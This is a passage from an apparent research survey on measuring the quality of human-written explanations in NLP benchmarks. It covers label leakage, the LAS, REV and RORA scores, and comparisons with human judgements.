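| None | 53.32% | 54.95% |
| 5%, original order | 93.94% | 76.66% |
| 30%, original order | 97.46% | 66.91% |
| 100%, original order | 97.79% | 76.33% |
| 5%, shuffled | 86.65% | 86.35% |
| 100%, shuffled | 97.30% | 96.56% |

After training with 5% of the explanations in their original order, the model lost 17 points when the test explanations were shuffled. With 30% it lost more than 30 points, so training with more explanations made it more dependent on the order, at least up to 30%. A model trained on shuffled explanations did about equally well on shuffled and unshuffled ones.

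The order of the ECQA explanations helped even a model that had never trained on them. After training with 20% of the CoS-E explanations, T5 got 83.40% right with ECQA explanations in their original order and 62.71% when they were shuffled. It had probably learned from CoS-E to look for an option named in the text, and the first option named in an ECQA explanation is usually the right one.

Sun and colleagues recommend shuffling ECQA explanations before training. This removes the clue given by the order of the statements, but their content can still give away the answer. One shuffled explanation, for example, still includes the statements that people wait in a reception area and that you can't wait along with a motel, hotel, chair or hospital, which leaves only one option. The 96.56% accuracy with shuffled explanations therefore doesn't show that the model reasons from the facts in them.

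### Explanations that do not contain the answer

The QuaRTz rules give away less of the answer. The rule for the question about boxes of feathers and bricks contains the word "heavier", so a model that only searched the rule for one of the answer options would choose "heavier", which is wrong because the feathers are lighter. To answer correctly, a model has to work out which box holds the denser material and apply the rule.

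T5 scored 70.88% on QuaRTz questions alone and 81.51% when Sun and colleagues trained and tested it with all the rules. The 10.6-point gain has a standard error of about two points if the accuracies are independent, so the choice of test questions is unlikely to explain it. This is better evidence that T5 can use an explanation without reading off the answer than the results on the 59 CoS-E questions.

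The gain from rules took much more training than the gains from leaking explanations. Accuracy was 67.86% with rules attached to 5% of the training questions and 71.51% with 30%, hardly better than with no rules. On CoS-E, 5% was enough to raise accuracy with leaking explanations to almost 90%. T5 apparently learns to copy an answer much more easily than to apply a rule, so a large gain after very little training is a sign of leakage.

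### What the gains of 47% and 57% mean

Sun and colleagues summarise their results by saying that training with only 5% of explanations can improve performance by 47.22% on CoS-E and 57.14% on ECQA, after controlling for leakage. These are relative increases. The calculations are

CoS-E: (59.89 − 40.68) / 40.68 = 47.22%

ECQA: (86.35 − 54.95) / 54.95 = 57.14%

The gains are 19.2 and 31.4 percentage points. The 19.2-point gain, on CoS-E, covers only the 59 questions whose explanations add knowledge without leaking the answer, so each question is worth 1.7 points. On average, the model got about 35 of them right instead of 24.

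The baselines matter more. The paper describes 40.68% as accuracy "without rationales", but it is the accuracy of a model trained without explanations but given them at test time. The same is true of the 54.95% for ECQA. Like the T5 models that Yao and colleagues tested on CoS-E v1.0, this model did worse when unfamiliar text was added to the questions. Part of each gain therefore only makes up for that loss.

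The ECQA gain is still large, at 29.4 points over the 57.00% scored on bare questions. The CoS-E gain might be only about three points if the no-explanation model did as well on those 59 questions as on the rest. The ECQA figure also controls only for sentence order, because the shuffled explanations still name the answer.

QuaRTz shows how misleading this baseline can be. When the no-explanation model received the rules at test time, its accuracy fell to 38.27%, below the 50% expected from guessing. The fully trained model's 81.51% would be a 113% improvement over that figure, but it is a 15% improvement over the accuracy on the bare questions.

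### LAS: averaging over leaking and non-leaking explanations

Sorting explanations by hand is slow, so researchers have tried to adjust the score for leakage instead. Hase and colleagues proposed leakage-adjusted simulatability (LAS). They designed it to score predictions of a model's own outputs, but the same calculation works with correct labels and human explanations.

The method uses a single evaluation model, which has to answer from the question and explanation together, from the question alone, and from the explanation alone. During training, the researchers randomly remove the question or the explanation from some inputs, which largely avoids testing the model on types of input that are new to it. They found that without this step, the model relied too much on explanations and did worse on questions alone than a model trained only on questions.

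For each example i, let dᵢ be the change that the explanation makes: 1 if the model is right only with the explanation, −1 if it is right only without it, and 0 otherwise. The explanation counts as leaking if the model is right from the explanation alone. With n₁ leaking and n₀ non-leaking examples,

LAS₁ = (1/n₁) × (sum of dᵢ over leaking examples)

LAS₀ = (1/n₀) × (sum of dᵢ over non-leaking examples)

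LAS = (LAS₀ + LAS₁) / 2.

The table shows eight invented questions.

| Question | Explanation alone | Question alone | Both | Change dᵢ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | wrong | right | +1 |
| 2 | right | wrong | right | +1 |
| 3 | right | wrong | right | +1 |
| 4 | right | right | right | 0 |
| 5 | right | right | right | 0 |
| 6 | right | right | right | 0 |
| 7 | wrong | right | wrong | −1 |
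| 8 | wrong | wrong | wrong | 0 |

The model gets four questions right without explanations and six with them, a plain gain of 2/8, or 25 points. The first six explanations leak, so LAS₁ is 3/6 = 0.5. The other two don't, so LAS₀ is −1/2 = −0.5. LAS is the average of the two, which is zero. The explanations helped only where they gave the answer away, but the plain gain is still positive because most of the explanations leak.

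With so few non-leaking explanations, each has a large effect on the score. If the model had also got question 7 right with its explanation, LAS would have risen from 0 to 0.25. In e-SNLI, where about 97% of explanations leak, a non-leaking example counts about 32 times as much as a leaking one. *Logical Satisfiability of Counterfactuals for Faithful Explanations in NLI* raises the related objection that frequent leakage can defeat the purpose of averaging over the groups.

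On CoS-E v1.0, human explanations had a leakage-adjusted simulatability (LAS) score of 14.7 points, with a 95% margin of 3.8. The gain without this adjustment was about 21 points, estimated against a separate T5 model trained without explanations. On e-SNLI, LAS was 4.3 points and the unadjusted gain was about 10. Two more training runs gave similar LAS scores on CoS-E (15.5 and 16.2) but less consistent ones on e-SNLI (1.7 and 5.3). When the researchers replaced T5 with RoBERTa-large, the e-SNLI score was −1.1 with a margin of 2.7, so even the sign of the score depends on the evaluation model.

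Grouping explanations by whether they leak the answer doesn't fully separate good ones from bad ones. The non-leaking group contains both useful facts and mistakes. For a question about when people buy more products, where the answer was "economic boom", one person's whole explanation was "being able to use", which is one of the wrong options. In the leaking group, the model can raise its accuracy by copying the answer. LAS reduces the weight of those gains to one half but doesn't remove them.

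### REV: measuring what an explanation adds to a vacuous one

Another approach is to give the answer away on purpose and see whether the explanation adds anything. Chen, Brahman and colleagues (2022) found in *REV* that vacuous explanations of ECQA answers, which state the answer but add nothing to it, scored quite high on both LAS and plain accuracy gain. Their own score uses a vacuous explanation as the baseline.

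A language model first turns each question and its answer into a statement, such as "Personal mushrooms can be kept fresh in the refrigerator." For e-SNLI, the statement comes from a filled-in template such as "[premise] implies [hypothesis]", which another model paraphrases so that the evaluation models can't simply learn the template.

They then train two models to predict the label. One, g′, sees only the vacuous statement b. The other, g, sees the statement and the explanation e. If y is the label, the score for one example is

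REV = log g(y | e, b) − log g′(y | b),

and the dataset's score is the average over all test examples. Suppose g′ gives the right label a probability of 0.5. If the explanation raises this to 0.8, REV is log(0.8/0.5) = 0.47, using natural logarithms. If the explanation lowers it to 0.25, REV is −0.69, which Chen and colleagues interpret as a sign that the explanation doesn't support the label. A score of zero means that it adds nothing to the vacuous statement. Because REV uses probabilities, it can register changes that are too small to turn a wrong answer into a right one.

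Human explanations scored 1.39 on QuaRTz, 0.79 on ECQA, 0.24 on CoS-E and 0.08 on e-SNLI. The high QuaRTz score and the low CoS-E score fit the other evidence. Chen and colleagues attribute the low e-SNLI score to explanations that follow templates such as "A implies B" and give no reasoning.

Another possible reason is that REV can't exceed −log g′(y | b), because a probability can't exceed 1. The maximum score is therefore lowest when the vacuous statement reveals the most about the label. For example, "A dog running in the surf indicates a dog is at the beach" all but states that the label is entailment. If g′ already assigns the right label a probability of 0.95 from a statement like this, even a perfect explanation can score only about 0.05.

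To test whether REV rewards any text that mentions the answer, the team took 250 ECQA answers and found a sentence about each in a database of general facts. For "bark," the answer to a question about how dogs communicate with each other, the sentence was "Bark is covering." It scored −4.37, while the human explanation scored 2.11. REV also scored the human explanations higher on average, at 1.14 compared with 0.26 for the irrelevant sentences, although sentences that explain nothing should ideally score zero or less.

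REV has a stranger weakness because neither of its models sees the original question. Jiang, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *RORA*, found that an explanation that only repeats the question gets a REV score of 0.436. This is likely because the model can compare the question with the vacuous statement and identify the answer as whatever appears only in the statement. A person judging the explanation would already have the question, so they would learn nothing from the explanation.

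### RORA: training the evaluation model to ignore leaks

Researchers can avoid leaks in long model-written reasoning by cutting the text before it states the answer. *Reasoning that Travels* (2026) looks for the earliest segment that contains the complete answer. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) gives one model the beginning of another model's reasoning, then recalculates the benefit without the cases where that beginning already contains the answer. Cutting would rarely work for the human explanations here, because CoS-E explanations are usually too short to cut and ECQA explanations start with the correct option.

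Deleting the words that reveal the answer from an explanation doesn't work well. *READER* (2026) describes a system that judges whether a person or an AI wrote a text and explains its verdict. After the researchers removed the words "AI" and "human" from the explanations, another model could still predict the verdicts from them. The gaps left by deleted words can also hint at the answer. In English, "not" usually needs a helping verb, so a gap before the main verb can suggest that a negation is missing. Jiang and colleagues found in pilot experiments that models learned to use such traces.

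Their method, RORA, keeps natural sentences but makes the leaking words useless as clues. It has four steps:

1. **Find the leaking words.** A small, simple model learns to predict the label from explanations alone. The researchers calculate how much each word contributes to its predictions, averaged over the dataset, and mark words above a threshold. They choose a small model because it is unlikely to learn real reasoning and will rely on shortcuts.
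2. **Rewrite them for every label.** A T5 model fills the marked places with words that suit each possible label, while the correct label stays the same. If the answer is True, one copy of the explanation might contain "The answer is True." and another "The answer is False."
3. **Train an evaluation model on all the copies.** The marked words now point to the right label in some copies and the wrong one in others, so the model has to rely on the rest of the explanation. An extra penalty pushes it to fit every copy equally well.
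4. **Compare it with a model that sees only the question.** Both models answer the test questions, and the evaluation model gets the original explanations.

With Φ for the evaluation model's parameters and L_c for its error on copy c, the training objective is

Σ_c [L_c(Φ) + λ × ‖∇_w L_c(w · Φ)‖²], evaluated at w = 1.

Here w is a dummy number that multiplies the model's output. If a small change in w would reduce the error on one copy, the model isn't the best fit for that copy and the penalty increases. The setting λ controls how much the penalty counts. With Θ for the question-only model, x for the question and e for the explanation, the final score is the test-set average of

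log p_Φ(y | x, e) − log p_Θ(y | x).

According to Jiang and colleagues, marking too many words does limited damage because T5 tends to put back the same word unless that word depends strongly on the label. However, RORA's scores depend on its settings. In their tests with a larger evaluation model, vacuous explanations scored close to zero only after they lowered the threshold from 0.1 to 0.01. When λ was above 100, all explanations' scores dropped towards zero. A team using RORA on new data would need some explanations with known leaks to check the settings.

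### Planting leaks on purpose

Jiang and colleagues built such a test from StrategyQA, which has true-or-false answers. The human explanations are lists of facts that leave the reader to infer the answer. For a question about whether Chuck Norris could ride a horse, the facts are that Norris is a person, horses are bigger than people, and people can ride horses. The researchers compared these facts with the sentence "The answer is True." (or False), with the facts followed by that sentence, and with a vacuous explanation that combines the question and answer into a statement.

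| Score | Human facts | Facts plus answer | Vacuous explanation | Bare answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain accuracy gain | 0.138 | 0.406 | 0.376 | 0.406 |
| LAS | 0.024 | undefined | 0.131 | undefined |
| REV | −0.038 | 0.145 | −0.005 | 0.147 |
| RORA | 0.115 | 0.119 | 0.043 | 0.038 |
| RORA without its leakage steps | 0.121 | 0.673 | 0.505 | 0.673 |

The scores use different scales, so only comparisons within a row make sense. The plain accuracy gain from the bare answer is about three times the gain from the human facts. Its 0.406 is probably the highest gain possible, because it matches the difference between a question-only model that gets 136 of the 229 test questions right and a model given the answer that gets all of them right. LAS is undefined when every explanation leaks, because there is no non-leaking group to average over. REV also ranks the bare answer first and gives the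 human facts a slightly negative score.

Only RORA scores the human facts clearly above the bare answer, and adding the answer to the facts barely changes their score. This comes from the steps that deal with leakage, since the same kind of model without them gives the bare answer 0.673 (last row). RORA with DeBERTa, a larger evaluation model, separates the explanations further, scoring the facts 0.381 and the bare answer 0.024.

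This test favours RORA, since Jiang and colleagues designed both. They decided in advance that a good score should be about the same for the facts with and without the answer, and lower for the answer alone, which is what RORA's training aims for. The planted leak is also easy to find because it uses almost the same words every time. Real leaks vary more, and some, like the sentence order in ECQA, don't depend on particular words, so replacing words might not remove them.

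The StrategyQA result also shows a limit of the simpler method of comparing real explanations with vacuous ones. The human-written facts raised accuracy by 13.8 points over the question alone, but accuracy with them was still 23.8 points lower than with vacuous explanations because the facts don't state the answer. The accuracy difference between real and vacuous explanations measures what an explanation adds beyond the answer only if the explanation also gives the answer away.

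ECQA explanations do, and there the problem is a lack of headroom:

| Score | CoS-E explanations | ECQA explanations | ECQA plus answer | Vacuous explanation | Bare answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain accuracy gain | 0.235 | 0.425 | 0.432 | 0.402 | 0.432 |
| LAS | 0.198 | 0.365 | 0.373 | 0.425 | 0.506 |
| REV | 0.128 | 0.284 | 0.271 | 0.013 | −0.010 |
| RORA | 0.398 | 1.30 | 1.33 | 0.325 | 0.025 |

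ECQA explanations raise accuracy only 2.3 points more than vacuous ones, probably because accuracy is near 100% with either. LAS ranks the bare answer above the human explanations. REV and RORA both score the ECQA explanations far above the vacuous ones, so REV doesn't fail on this dataset as it does on StrategyQA. Jiang and colleagues suggest that REV does better on ECQA because the label is different for each question, and the statement alone doesn't show which part of it is the answer.

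Under RORA, CoS-E explanations score only slightly higher than vacuous ones (0.398 against 0.325), which fits the finding that most CoS-E explanations add no knowledge. ECQA's score of 1.30 is harder to interpret because its explanations rule out the wrong options one by one, and RORA may not count every such clue as a leak. None of these scores measures whether an explanation is true, which Chen and colleagues and Jiang and colleagues both list as a limitation.

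### Whether a leak makes an explanation worse

Hase and colleagues write that they "do not think label leakage means an explanation is bad". They expect good explanations to leak more often than not, and crowd workers in their study tended to rate leaking explanations higher. Sun and colleagues agree that a leak doesn't make an explanation less useful to people, and think it natural for an explanation to lead explicitly to the correct answer. For example, someone who wants to know why the answer is Mexico already knows the answer, so an explanation that mentions Mexico doesn't give it away.

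For some tasks, a complete explanation almost inevitably reveals the answer. Anyone who understands an explanation of why two statements can't both be true also knows that the label is "contradiction". To hide the label, an annotator would have to leave out the last step of the argument.

Camburu and colleagues made use of the leaks by training one model to write an explanation for each pair of sentences and another to predict the label from that explanation alone. This works only if explanations reveal their labels. The best version of this two-model system labelled 81.71% of the test set correctly, compared with 83.96% for a model that chose the label first and then explained it. But in a hand-checked sample, 64.27% of the two-model system's explanations were correct, compared with 34.68% for the label-first model.

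Jiang and colleagues are stricter, arguing that an explanation should support its answer through a mechanism, such as a chain of deductions, and that restating the answer only raises a model's confidence in it. This is a good objection to "discount shop retail shop", but not to the coffee explanation, which also gives a reason for the answer it names.

Dataset builders can therefore let explanations meant for people give away the answer. If they also want to test whether a model can reason from the text, they can ask annotators to write the supporting facts separately from the conclusion, as in StrategyQA, and give the model only the facts.

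## Comparing the score with people's judgements

On CoS-E, T5's accuracy rose from 57% with the questions alone to 78% with human explanations added, mostly because the explanations gave away the answers. A dataset builder can't tell from that gain whether people would find the explanations good. To learn that, researchers have to collect people's judgements, and the results depend a great deal on which questions the researchers ask.

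### Ratings, preferences and people's own accuracy

A person can rate an explanation on some criterion or pick the better of two explanations. Both show perceived quality. A person can also try to answer the question, which gives a human version of task benefit:

human gain = people's accuracy with explanations − people's accuracy without them.

The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) lists ratings, studies of people's decisions, and comparisons with human-written explanations as common methods for evaluating explanations.

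Ratings of a text may not match the human gain it produces. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) gave high-school graduates difficult science and mathematics problems with a model's answer, which was wrong half the time, and asked whether the answer was correct. Each of the five groups had 25 people and saw a different kind of model-written text. People who saw only the answer judged it correctly 53.8% of the time. Those who also saw the model's full reasoning did so 60.4% of the time, which tied for the best result. Yet people found full reasoning and summaries of it the least helpful for understanding how the model had reached its answer. With about 200 judgements per group, the 6.6-point gain could be chance. Accuracy and ratings also measure different things here, because a text can help someone spot a wrong answer without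 making the model's method clearer.

### Collecting judgements that match the score

People should judge the same explanations that the model receives, for the same questions, without knowing who wrote them. The instructions should name one criterion. If raters are asked only whether an explanation is good, one may reward grammar and another new facts.

Several raters should judge each explanation, because one person's view may be unusual. Researchers then usually take the majority answer and report how far the raters agreed. A common measure for three or more raters is Fleiss' kappa,

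κ = (P − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ),

where P is the share of rater pairs that agree and Pₑ is the share that would agree by chance. Suppose raters say "yes" to 80% of explanations. Two people answering at random in that proportion would agree 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the time. If they actually agree 76% of the time, κ is only 0.08/0.32 = 0.25. A low κ can therefore go with a lot of raw agreement when nearly all the answers are the same.

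Researchers can compare the judgements with a model-based score in two ways. They can check whether both put several sources of explanations, such as datasets or models, in the same order. They can also compare the two explanation by explanation, often with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if the two orders are identical and 0 if they are unrelated. The second test is much harder to pass. A score can show that one dataset is better than another and still be a poor guide to which of two explanations to keep.

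### What people think of CoS-E and ECQA

Sun and colleagues showed crowd workers 120 CommonsenseQA questions with their correct answers and the human explanations from both CoS-E and ECQA. Three workers per question decided which explanation provided additional background knowledge.

| Majority answer | Share of questions |
|---|---|
| Only the ECQA explanation | 65.0% |
| Only the CoS-E explanation | 9.2% |
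| Both | 20.8% |
| Neither | 5.0% |

Adding the "both" answers to each dataset's own share gives 85.8% for ECQA and 30.0% for CoS-E. The percentages in the paper's abstract and introduction don't match this table. The workers' agreement on background knowledge was 0.43. They also marked whether each explanation leaked the answer, with agreement of 0.26 for ECQA and 0.30 for CoS-E. Sun and colleagues call all three values moderate, but by a common convention, values between 0.2 and 0.4 are only fair.

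Percentages like the 30.0% for CoS-E depend on who is judging and what they can compare the explanation with. In a second study with the same 120 questions, the team paired each human explanation with one that T5 had written after training on the same dataset. The workers found background knowledge in about 46% of the human CoS-E explanations and 63% of the human ECQA ones, so ECQA came out ahead in both crowd studies. CoS-E probably did better than in the first study because it was no longer being compared with ECQA, and ECQA probably did worse because it was being compared with T5's imitations of it. One of the researchers also sorted all 1,221 CoS-E validation explanations by hand and found that only 11.5% added background knowledge.

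Sun and colleagues also tested both points indirectly, with 100 questions. To check for leaks, they showed people the explanation and the answer options without the question. People picked the right answer from 43% of CoS-E explanations and 78% of ECQA explanations, with agreement of 0.73. Workers in the first study had marked similar shares as leaking, 43.3% and 83.3%.

To check whether explanations supplied background knowledge, the team wrote vacuous alternatives and asked people which text they would use to explain the answer to someone who lacked the necessary knowledge. One CoS-E explanation reads "dress shop can a human find clothes that aren't pants". The vacuous alternative was "A human can find clothes at dress shop that aren't pants."

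| Preferred explanation | CoS-E | ECQA |
|---|---|---|
| Human explanation from the dataset | 3% | 73% |
| Vacuous explanation | 5% | 9% |
| Neither | 92% | 14% |
| Either | 0% | 4% |

Agreement was 0.61, again higher than in the direct study. People seem to answer more consistently when asked to guess or choose than when asked whether a text "leaks" or "adds knowledge", probably because guessing and choosing leave less room for interpretation.

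### How much of the mismatch leakage explains

People rejected almost all the CoS-E explanations, but T5 gained about 21 points from them, and Yao and colleagues reported a positive TREU score for them on both T5 and BART. Leakage can explain most of this mismatch. It is clearest for the 547 explanations that leak the answer and add no knowledge, which give a model exactly what it needs to find the answer but don't help a person understand it. Assuming T5 would have been equally accurate on every group of questions without explanations, this group accounts for about 215 of the 262 extra right answers, or 82%.

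People favour the ECQA explanations and T5 performs better with them, but perhaps for different reasons. Most of these explanations both add knowledge and leak the answer. People may favour them for the knowledge, while T5 may benefit from the leaked answer. The agreement would then be partly a coincidence.

T5's explanations show a mismatch in the other direction. When workers compared them with human CoS-E explanations, they found background knowledge in 37.5% of T5's and 46% of the human ones, a gap that could be chance with only 120 questions. But when Sun and colleagues trained and tested a model with T5's explanations, it got only 43.9% right, 13 points less than with the questions alone. T5 wrote its explanations without knowing the correct answer, so many of them probably supported a wrong one. Such an explanation can contain background knowledge and still mislead a model. Raters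 who judge only whether an explanation adds knowledge won't catch this, so they should also judge whether it supports the correct answer.

### Crowd ratings and LAS

Hase and colleagues compared LAS, their leakage-adjusted score, with ratings of individual explanations. Crowd workers rated one human explanation and four model-written ones for each of 200 test questions from CommonsenseQA and 200 from SNLI, using a five-point scale. The explanations appeared in random order and without labels. After the researchers removed unreliable workers, 902 ratings remained.

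The table gives the average rating according to how the explanation affected T5's prediction. A prediction counts as right if it matches the answer that the explanation was written for. For model-written explanations, that answer is the model's own output.

| Explanations | T5 right only without the explanation | No change | T5 right only with the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA, leaking | 2.39 | 2.65 | 2.58 |
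| CommonsenseQA, not leaking | 2.31 | 2.40 | 2.28 |
| SNLI, leaking | 2.96 | 3.25 | 3.18 |
| SNLI, not leaking | 2.78 | 2.94 | 2.61 |

In every row, the highest rating is in the middle column, although several of the differences are within the margins of error. If people preferred explanations that help T5, the ratings would rise from left to right. Hase and colleagues conclude that LAS does not correlate well with human ratings.

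The best predictor of a high rating was whether T5 could work out the answer from the explanation alone. In a regression, this raised the predicted rating by 0.21 points on CommonsenseQA and 0.27 on SNLI. Both effects are statistically significant but small on a five-point scale, so this leakage explains only a little of people's ratings. Whether T5 answered correctly when given both the question and the explanation was a weaker predictor, significant only on SNLI.

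This result is a problem for any score that corrects for leakage, because raters tended to prefer the explanations whose gains such a score discounts. Hase and colleagues suggest that collecting ratings without this preference may require a highly controlled setting.

### Experts in the model's place

The same team tested whether T5 is a reasonable substitute for a human reader. Three of the researchers took T5's place on 600 items, some with human explanations and some with explanations by one of their models. They gave three responses to each item, one from the question alone, one from the explanation alone and one from both, and no researcher saw the same item twice.

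The experts and T5 had a rank correlation of 0.53 on whether an explanation leaks, and 0.29 on whether it changes the prediction for the better or worse. The table gives the item counts for the second correlation.

| Effect on T5's prediction | Experts did worse | No change for experts | Experts did better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worse with the explanation | 23 | 56 | 6 |
| No change | 29 | 278 | 49 |
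| Better with the explanation | 5 | 104 | 50 |

On only 11 of the 600 items, the explanation helped either T5 or the experts and hurt the other. But of the 159 explanations that helped T5, only 50 also helped the experts. Hase and colleagues report that people could often answer from the question alone when T5 couldn't, and that some explanations confused T5 but not people.

Noise explains part of the disagreement. No expert saw the same item twice, so each "change" compares one expert who had the explanation with another who didn't. The experts' answers also matched the human labels only about 70% of the time. The correlation of 0.29 therefore probably underestimates how similarly explanations affect people and T5, but it is no reason to rely on the effect on T5 when judging a single explanation.

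### Two scores that ranked sources as people did

The evidence for REV and RORA is more favourable. Chen and colleagues had crowd workers judge explanations from four sources for 230 ECQA questions. People wrote one set, and T5 wrote the other three, one when given the correct answer, one after choosing an answer itself, and one before choosing an answer. Three workers decided whether each explanation justified its answer and, if so, rated how much new information it added, from 0 (none) to 3 (enough). Explanations that did not justify their answer scored −1.

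People ranked the sources in the order just given, with the human explanations first. REV produced the same ranking, while LAS and the plain accuracy gain reversed the last two sources. REV's only advantage in this comparison is therefore the order of those two sources. The rating questions also closely follow the definition of REV, which rewards new information that supports the answer.

Jiang and colleagues used nearly the same questions for explanations of 229 StrategyQA items, all written by models.

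| Who wrote the explanations | People's rating (−1 to 3) | RORA | Plain accuracy gain | LAS | REV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2.69 | 0.283 | 0.316 | 0.161 | −0.066 |
| GPT-3.5 | 2.32 | 0.253 | 0.311 | 0.215 | −0.083 |
| Llama 2 7B | 1.16 | 0.100 | 0.121 | 0.084 | −0.035 |
| Flan-T5 large | 0.39 | 0.061 | 0.071 | 0.027 | −0.013 |

RORA ranks the four models in the same order as people do, but so does the plain accuracy gain, which doesn't correct for leakage. REV matched people's judgements on ECQA but agrees with them on only one of the six pairs of models here, so agreement on one dataset evidently doesn't always carry over to another.

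With only four sources, a random ranking would match people's ranking about 4% of the time (1 in 24). These four models also differ so much in ability that almost any sensible measure should separate the top two from the bottom two. For individual explanations, RORA's correlation with people's ratings was 0.36 (0.37 by rank), compared with 0.05 (0.03 by rank) for REV. That is a real improvement, but it accounts for only about 13% of the variation in ratings. Disagreement among raters would lower the correlation even for a perfect score.

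The two studies also didn't have people rate the explanations that would have tested the scores hardest. Chen and colleagues left out the vacuous explanations because they had trained the workers to recognise them. Jiang and colleagues left out the bare answers, the vacuous explanations and the human-written StrategyQA facts. RORA scores those facts at 0.115, far below GPT-4's explanations, but without ratings we can't tell whether people would agree. For human-written explanations, the only support from these two studies is that ECQA comes first among four sources, a result that REV, LAS and the plain accuracy gain all reproduce.

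### Whether explanations help people answer

In *Are Machine Rationales (Not) Useful to Humans?*, Joshi, Liu and colleagues (2023) measured people's accuracy instead of their opinions. Five people answered each question, read a model-written explanation, and answered again. The researchers took the majority answer each time. They called an explanation useful if the answer changed from wrong to right, and not useful if the answer was wrong afterwards. If the answer was right both times, they labelled the explanation "unsure", because it may have made no difference.

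The table gives the results for StrategyQA, with the accuracy of each model when it answered and explained the questions itself.

| Who wrote the explanations | Useful | Not useful | Unsure | Model's own accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 20.3% | 25.8% | 53.9% | 60.0% |
| T5-3B | 18.1% | 35.2% | 46.7% | 56.7% |
| T5-Large | 15.1% | 44.1% | 40.8% | 67.0% |

Across all three models, 17.8% of explanations were useful on StrategyQA and 15.3% on OpenBookQA, a set of science questions. T5-Large answered the most StrategyQA questions correctly but wrote the least useful explanations. People answered correctly 55.9% of the time after reading its explanations and 74.2% of the time after reading GPT-3's.

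These categories don't show whether explanations helped people overall. "Not useful" covers both people who were wrong all along and people whom the explanation misled. On StrategyQA, the effect of explanations on accuracy could have been anywhere from a 17.8-point gain, if all the cases in this category were wrong from the start, to a 17.2-point loss, if all of them were right at first. The paper reports that many explanations misled people, but it doesn't give the separate count needed to work out the overall effect. The study also had no group that answered twice without an explanation, so some changes may come from having a second try.

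Whether a model answered a question correctly barely predicted whether its explanation was useful. The researchers measured this with Theil's U, which runs from 0 to 1 and shows how much knowing one category reduces uncertainty about another. It was 0.036 on StrategyQA and 0.022 on OpenBookQA. Similarity to the human-written explanation also predicted usefulness poorly.

The model was writing explanations here, not reading them, so this is not quite a test of task benefit. Joshi and colleagues came closer with their own score, which checks whether an explanation helps another model answer related questions, such as a rephrased version or one that needs similar reasoning. The score's association with usefulness to people was 0.227, much higher than 0.036 but still low. Copying the answer from the explanation helps less with related questions, because they may have different answers.

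In the one part of this study that included human-written explanations, the StrategyQA facts improved people's accuracy on the related questions more than any model's explanations did. This is some of the most direct evidence that such facts help people reason, though it comes from one dataset.

### Hints for spotting AI-written text

In *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning* (October 2026), Shu, Guo and colleagues showed volunteers short social-media posts and asked whether a person or an AI had written each one. The volunteers used explanations written by GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1, which gave hints about what to look for, such as "Look for em dashes", but no verdict.

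People were right in 51.3% of 21,263 decisions, barely better than chance. Another model, Qwen 3.6, scored 76.4% when it took the role of a participant and was given the same kind of hints. Qwen may already have been able to recognise AI text. The comparison doesn't show how much the hints helped either people or Qwen, because neither did the task without them.

However, the hints did influence people. A small model predicted people's choices correctly 60.8% of the time from the posts alone and 71.0% of the time when it also had the hints. On AI-written posts, people were right 65.3% of the time when the hint pointed to features typical of AI writing and 37.3% of the time when it pointed to those typical of human writing.

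Shu and colleagues then used their record of real decisions to train Qwen to write better hints. The small model predicted how likely a reader was to decide correctly after each hint, and training rewarded hints that raised that likelihood. In a separate experiment, they randomly assigned 693 people to see either these hints or hints from one of three other training methods.

| What training rewarded | People's estimated accuracy |
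|---|---|
| Predicted correct decisions, based on real people's choices | 63.7% |
| Predicted correct decisions, based on choices by a model | 55.1% |
| Correct verdicts by the model that wrote the hints | 54.6% |
| Hints that a model judge preferred | 51.0% |

The estimates adjust for differences between participants and posts. The methods in this table can be compared fairly with each other, and training on human decisions did 8.6 points better than the next method. The 51.3% comes from an earlier phase with different posts and participants, so subtracting it from 63.7% doesn't reliably measure the gain.

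The third row is the most relevant to judging explanations by a model's accuracy. A model trained to give correct verdicts classified 85.7% of test posts correctly, but people who read its hints were right only about 55% of the time.

Even the best hints may help people partly because they reveal the model's verdict. A hint about "neatly balanced" phrases suggests an AI author without naming one, and people clearly followed such suggestions. Comparing these results with those of a group that saw only the model's verdict would show whether the hints teach people anything more.

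### Why the measures diverge

Readers' prior knowledge is one likely reason that explanations that help a model don't always help people. An explanation can't make someone more accurate if they already know the answer. Joshi and colleagues avoided CommonsenseQA and natural language inference for this reason, since people already did better than models on them. In the study by Hase and colleagues, 104 explanations helped T5 but made no difference to the experts, which is consistent with this. Palod and colleagues found that full reasoning and summaries helped most when people were familiar with a problem, while arguments for and against the answer helped most when they weren't. But people rated their own familiarity, and no study here varied what readers knew while keeping the explanations the same.

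Length may also matter, because extra text can give a model more to learn from while tiring a person. Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, trained four models to write different kinds of reasoning before answering questions about events that overlap in time. Training on long reasoning from DeepSeek R1 gave the highest accuracy for three of the four models. People found this reasoning the hardest to follow, rating it 3.46 out of 5, compared with 4.54 for summaries of under 100 words. The summaries also left out content, so the study doesn't isolate the effect of length. It is also only indirect evidence about human explanations used as input, because the models learned to write the reasoning themselves.

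The effect of style is mostly conjecture. Yao and colleagues suspect that negation confuses an untrained T5, but none of these studies gave both people and models two versions of an explanation that differed only in wording.

Models may also ignore errors that make people reject an explanation. Sun and colleagues' results support this for useless text. After training with all the CoS-E explanations, T5 was about as accurate with explanations that neither leaked the answer nor added useful information as it was on bare questions, so text like the sentence about rivers and valleys did little harm. This may not extend to false statements, which none of these studies inserted deliberately. People can overlook false statements too. One explanation that Joshi and colleagues counted as useful dates the start of the Harlem Renaissance to the late 1600s, more than two centuries too early.

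The best-tested reason the score can differ from people's judgements is that models use cues that people may not notice. Shuffling the sentences of ECQA explanations lowered T5's accuracy by 17 points or more when it had been trained on the original order. Nobody asked people to rate or use both versions, so the experiment doesn't show whether the order matters to them.

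## What the score shows about faithfulness

People wrote the explanations in CoS-E, ECQA and e-SNLI to justify correct labels, so these texts don't describe how T5 chooses an option. A rise in T5's accuracy shows only that T5 can use the explanations in some way.

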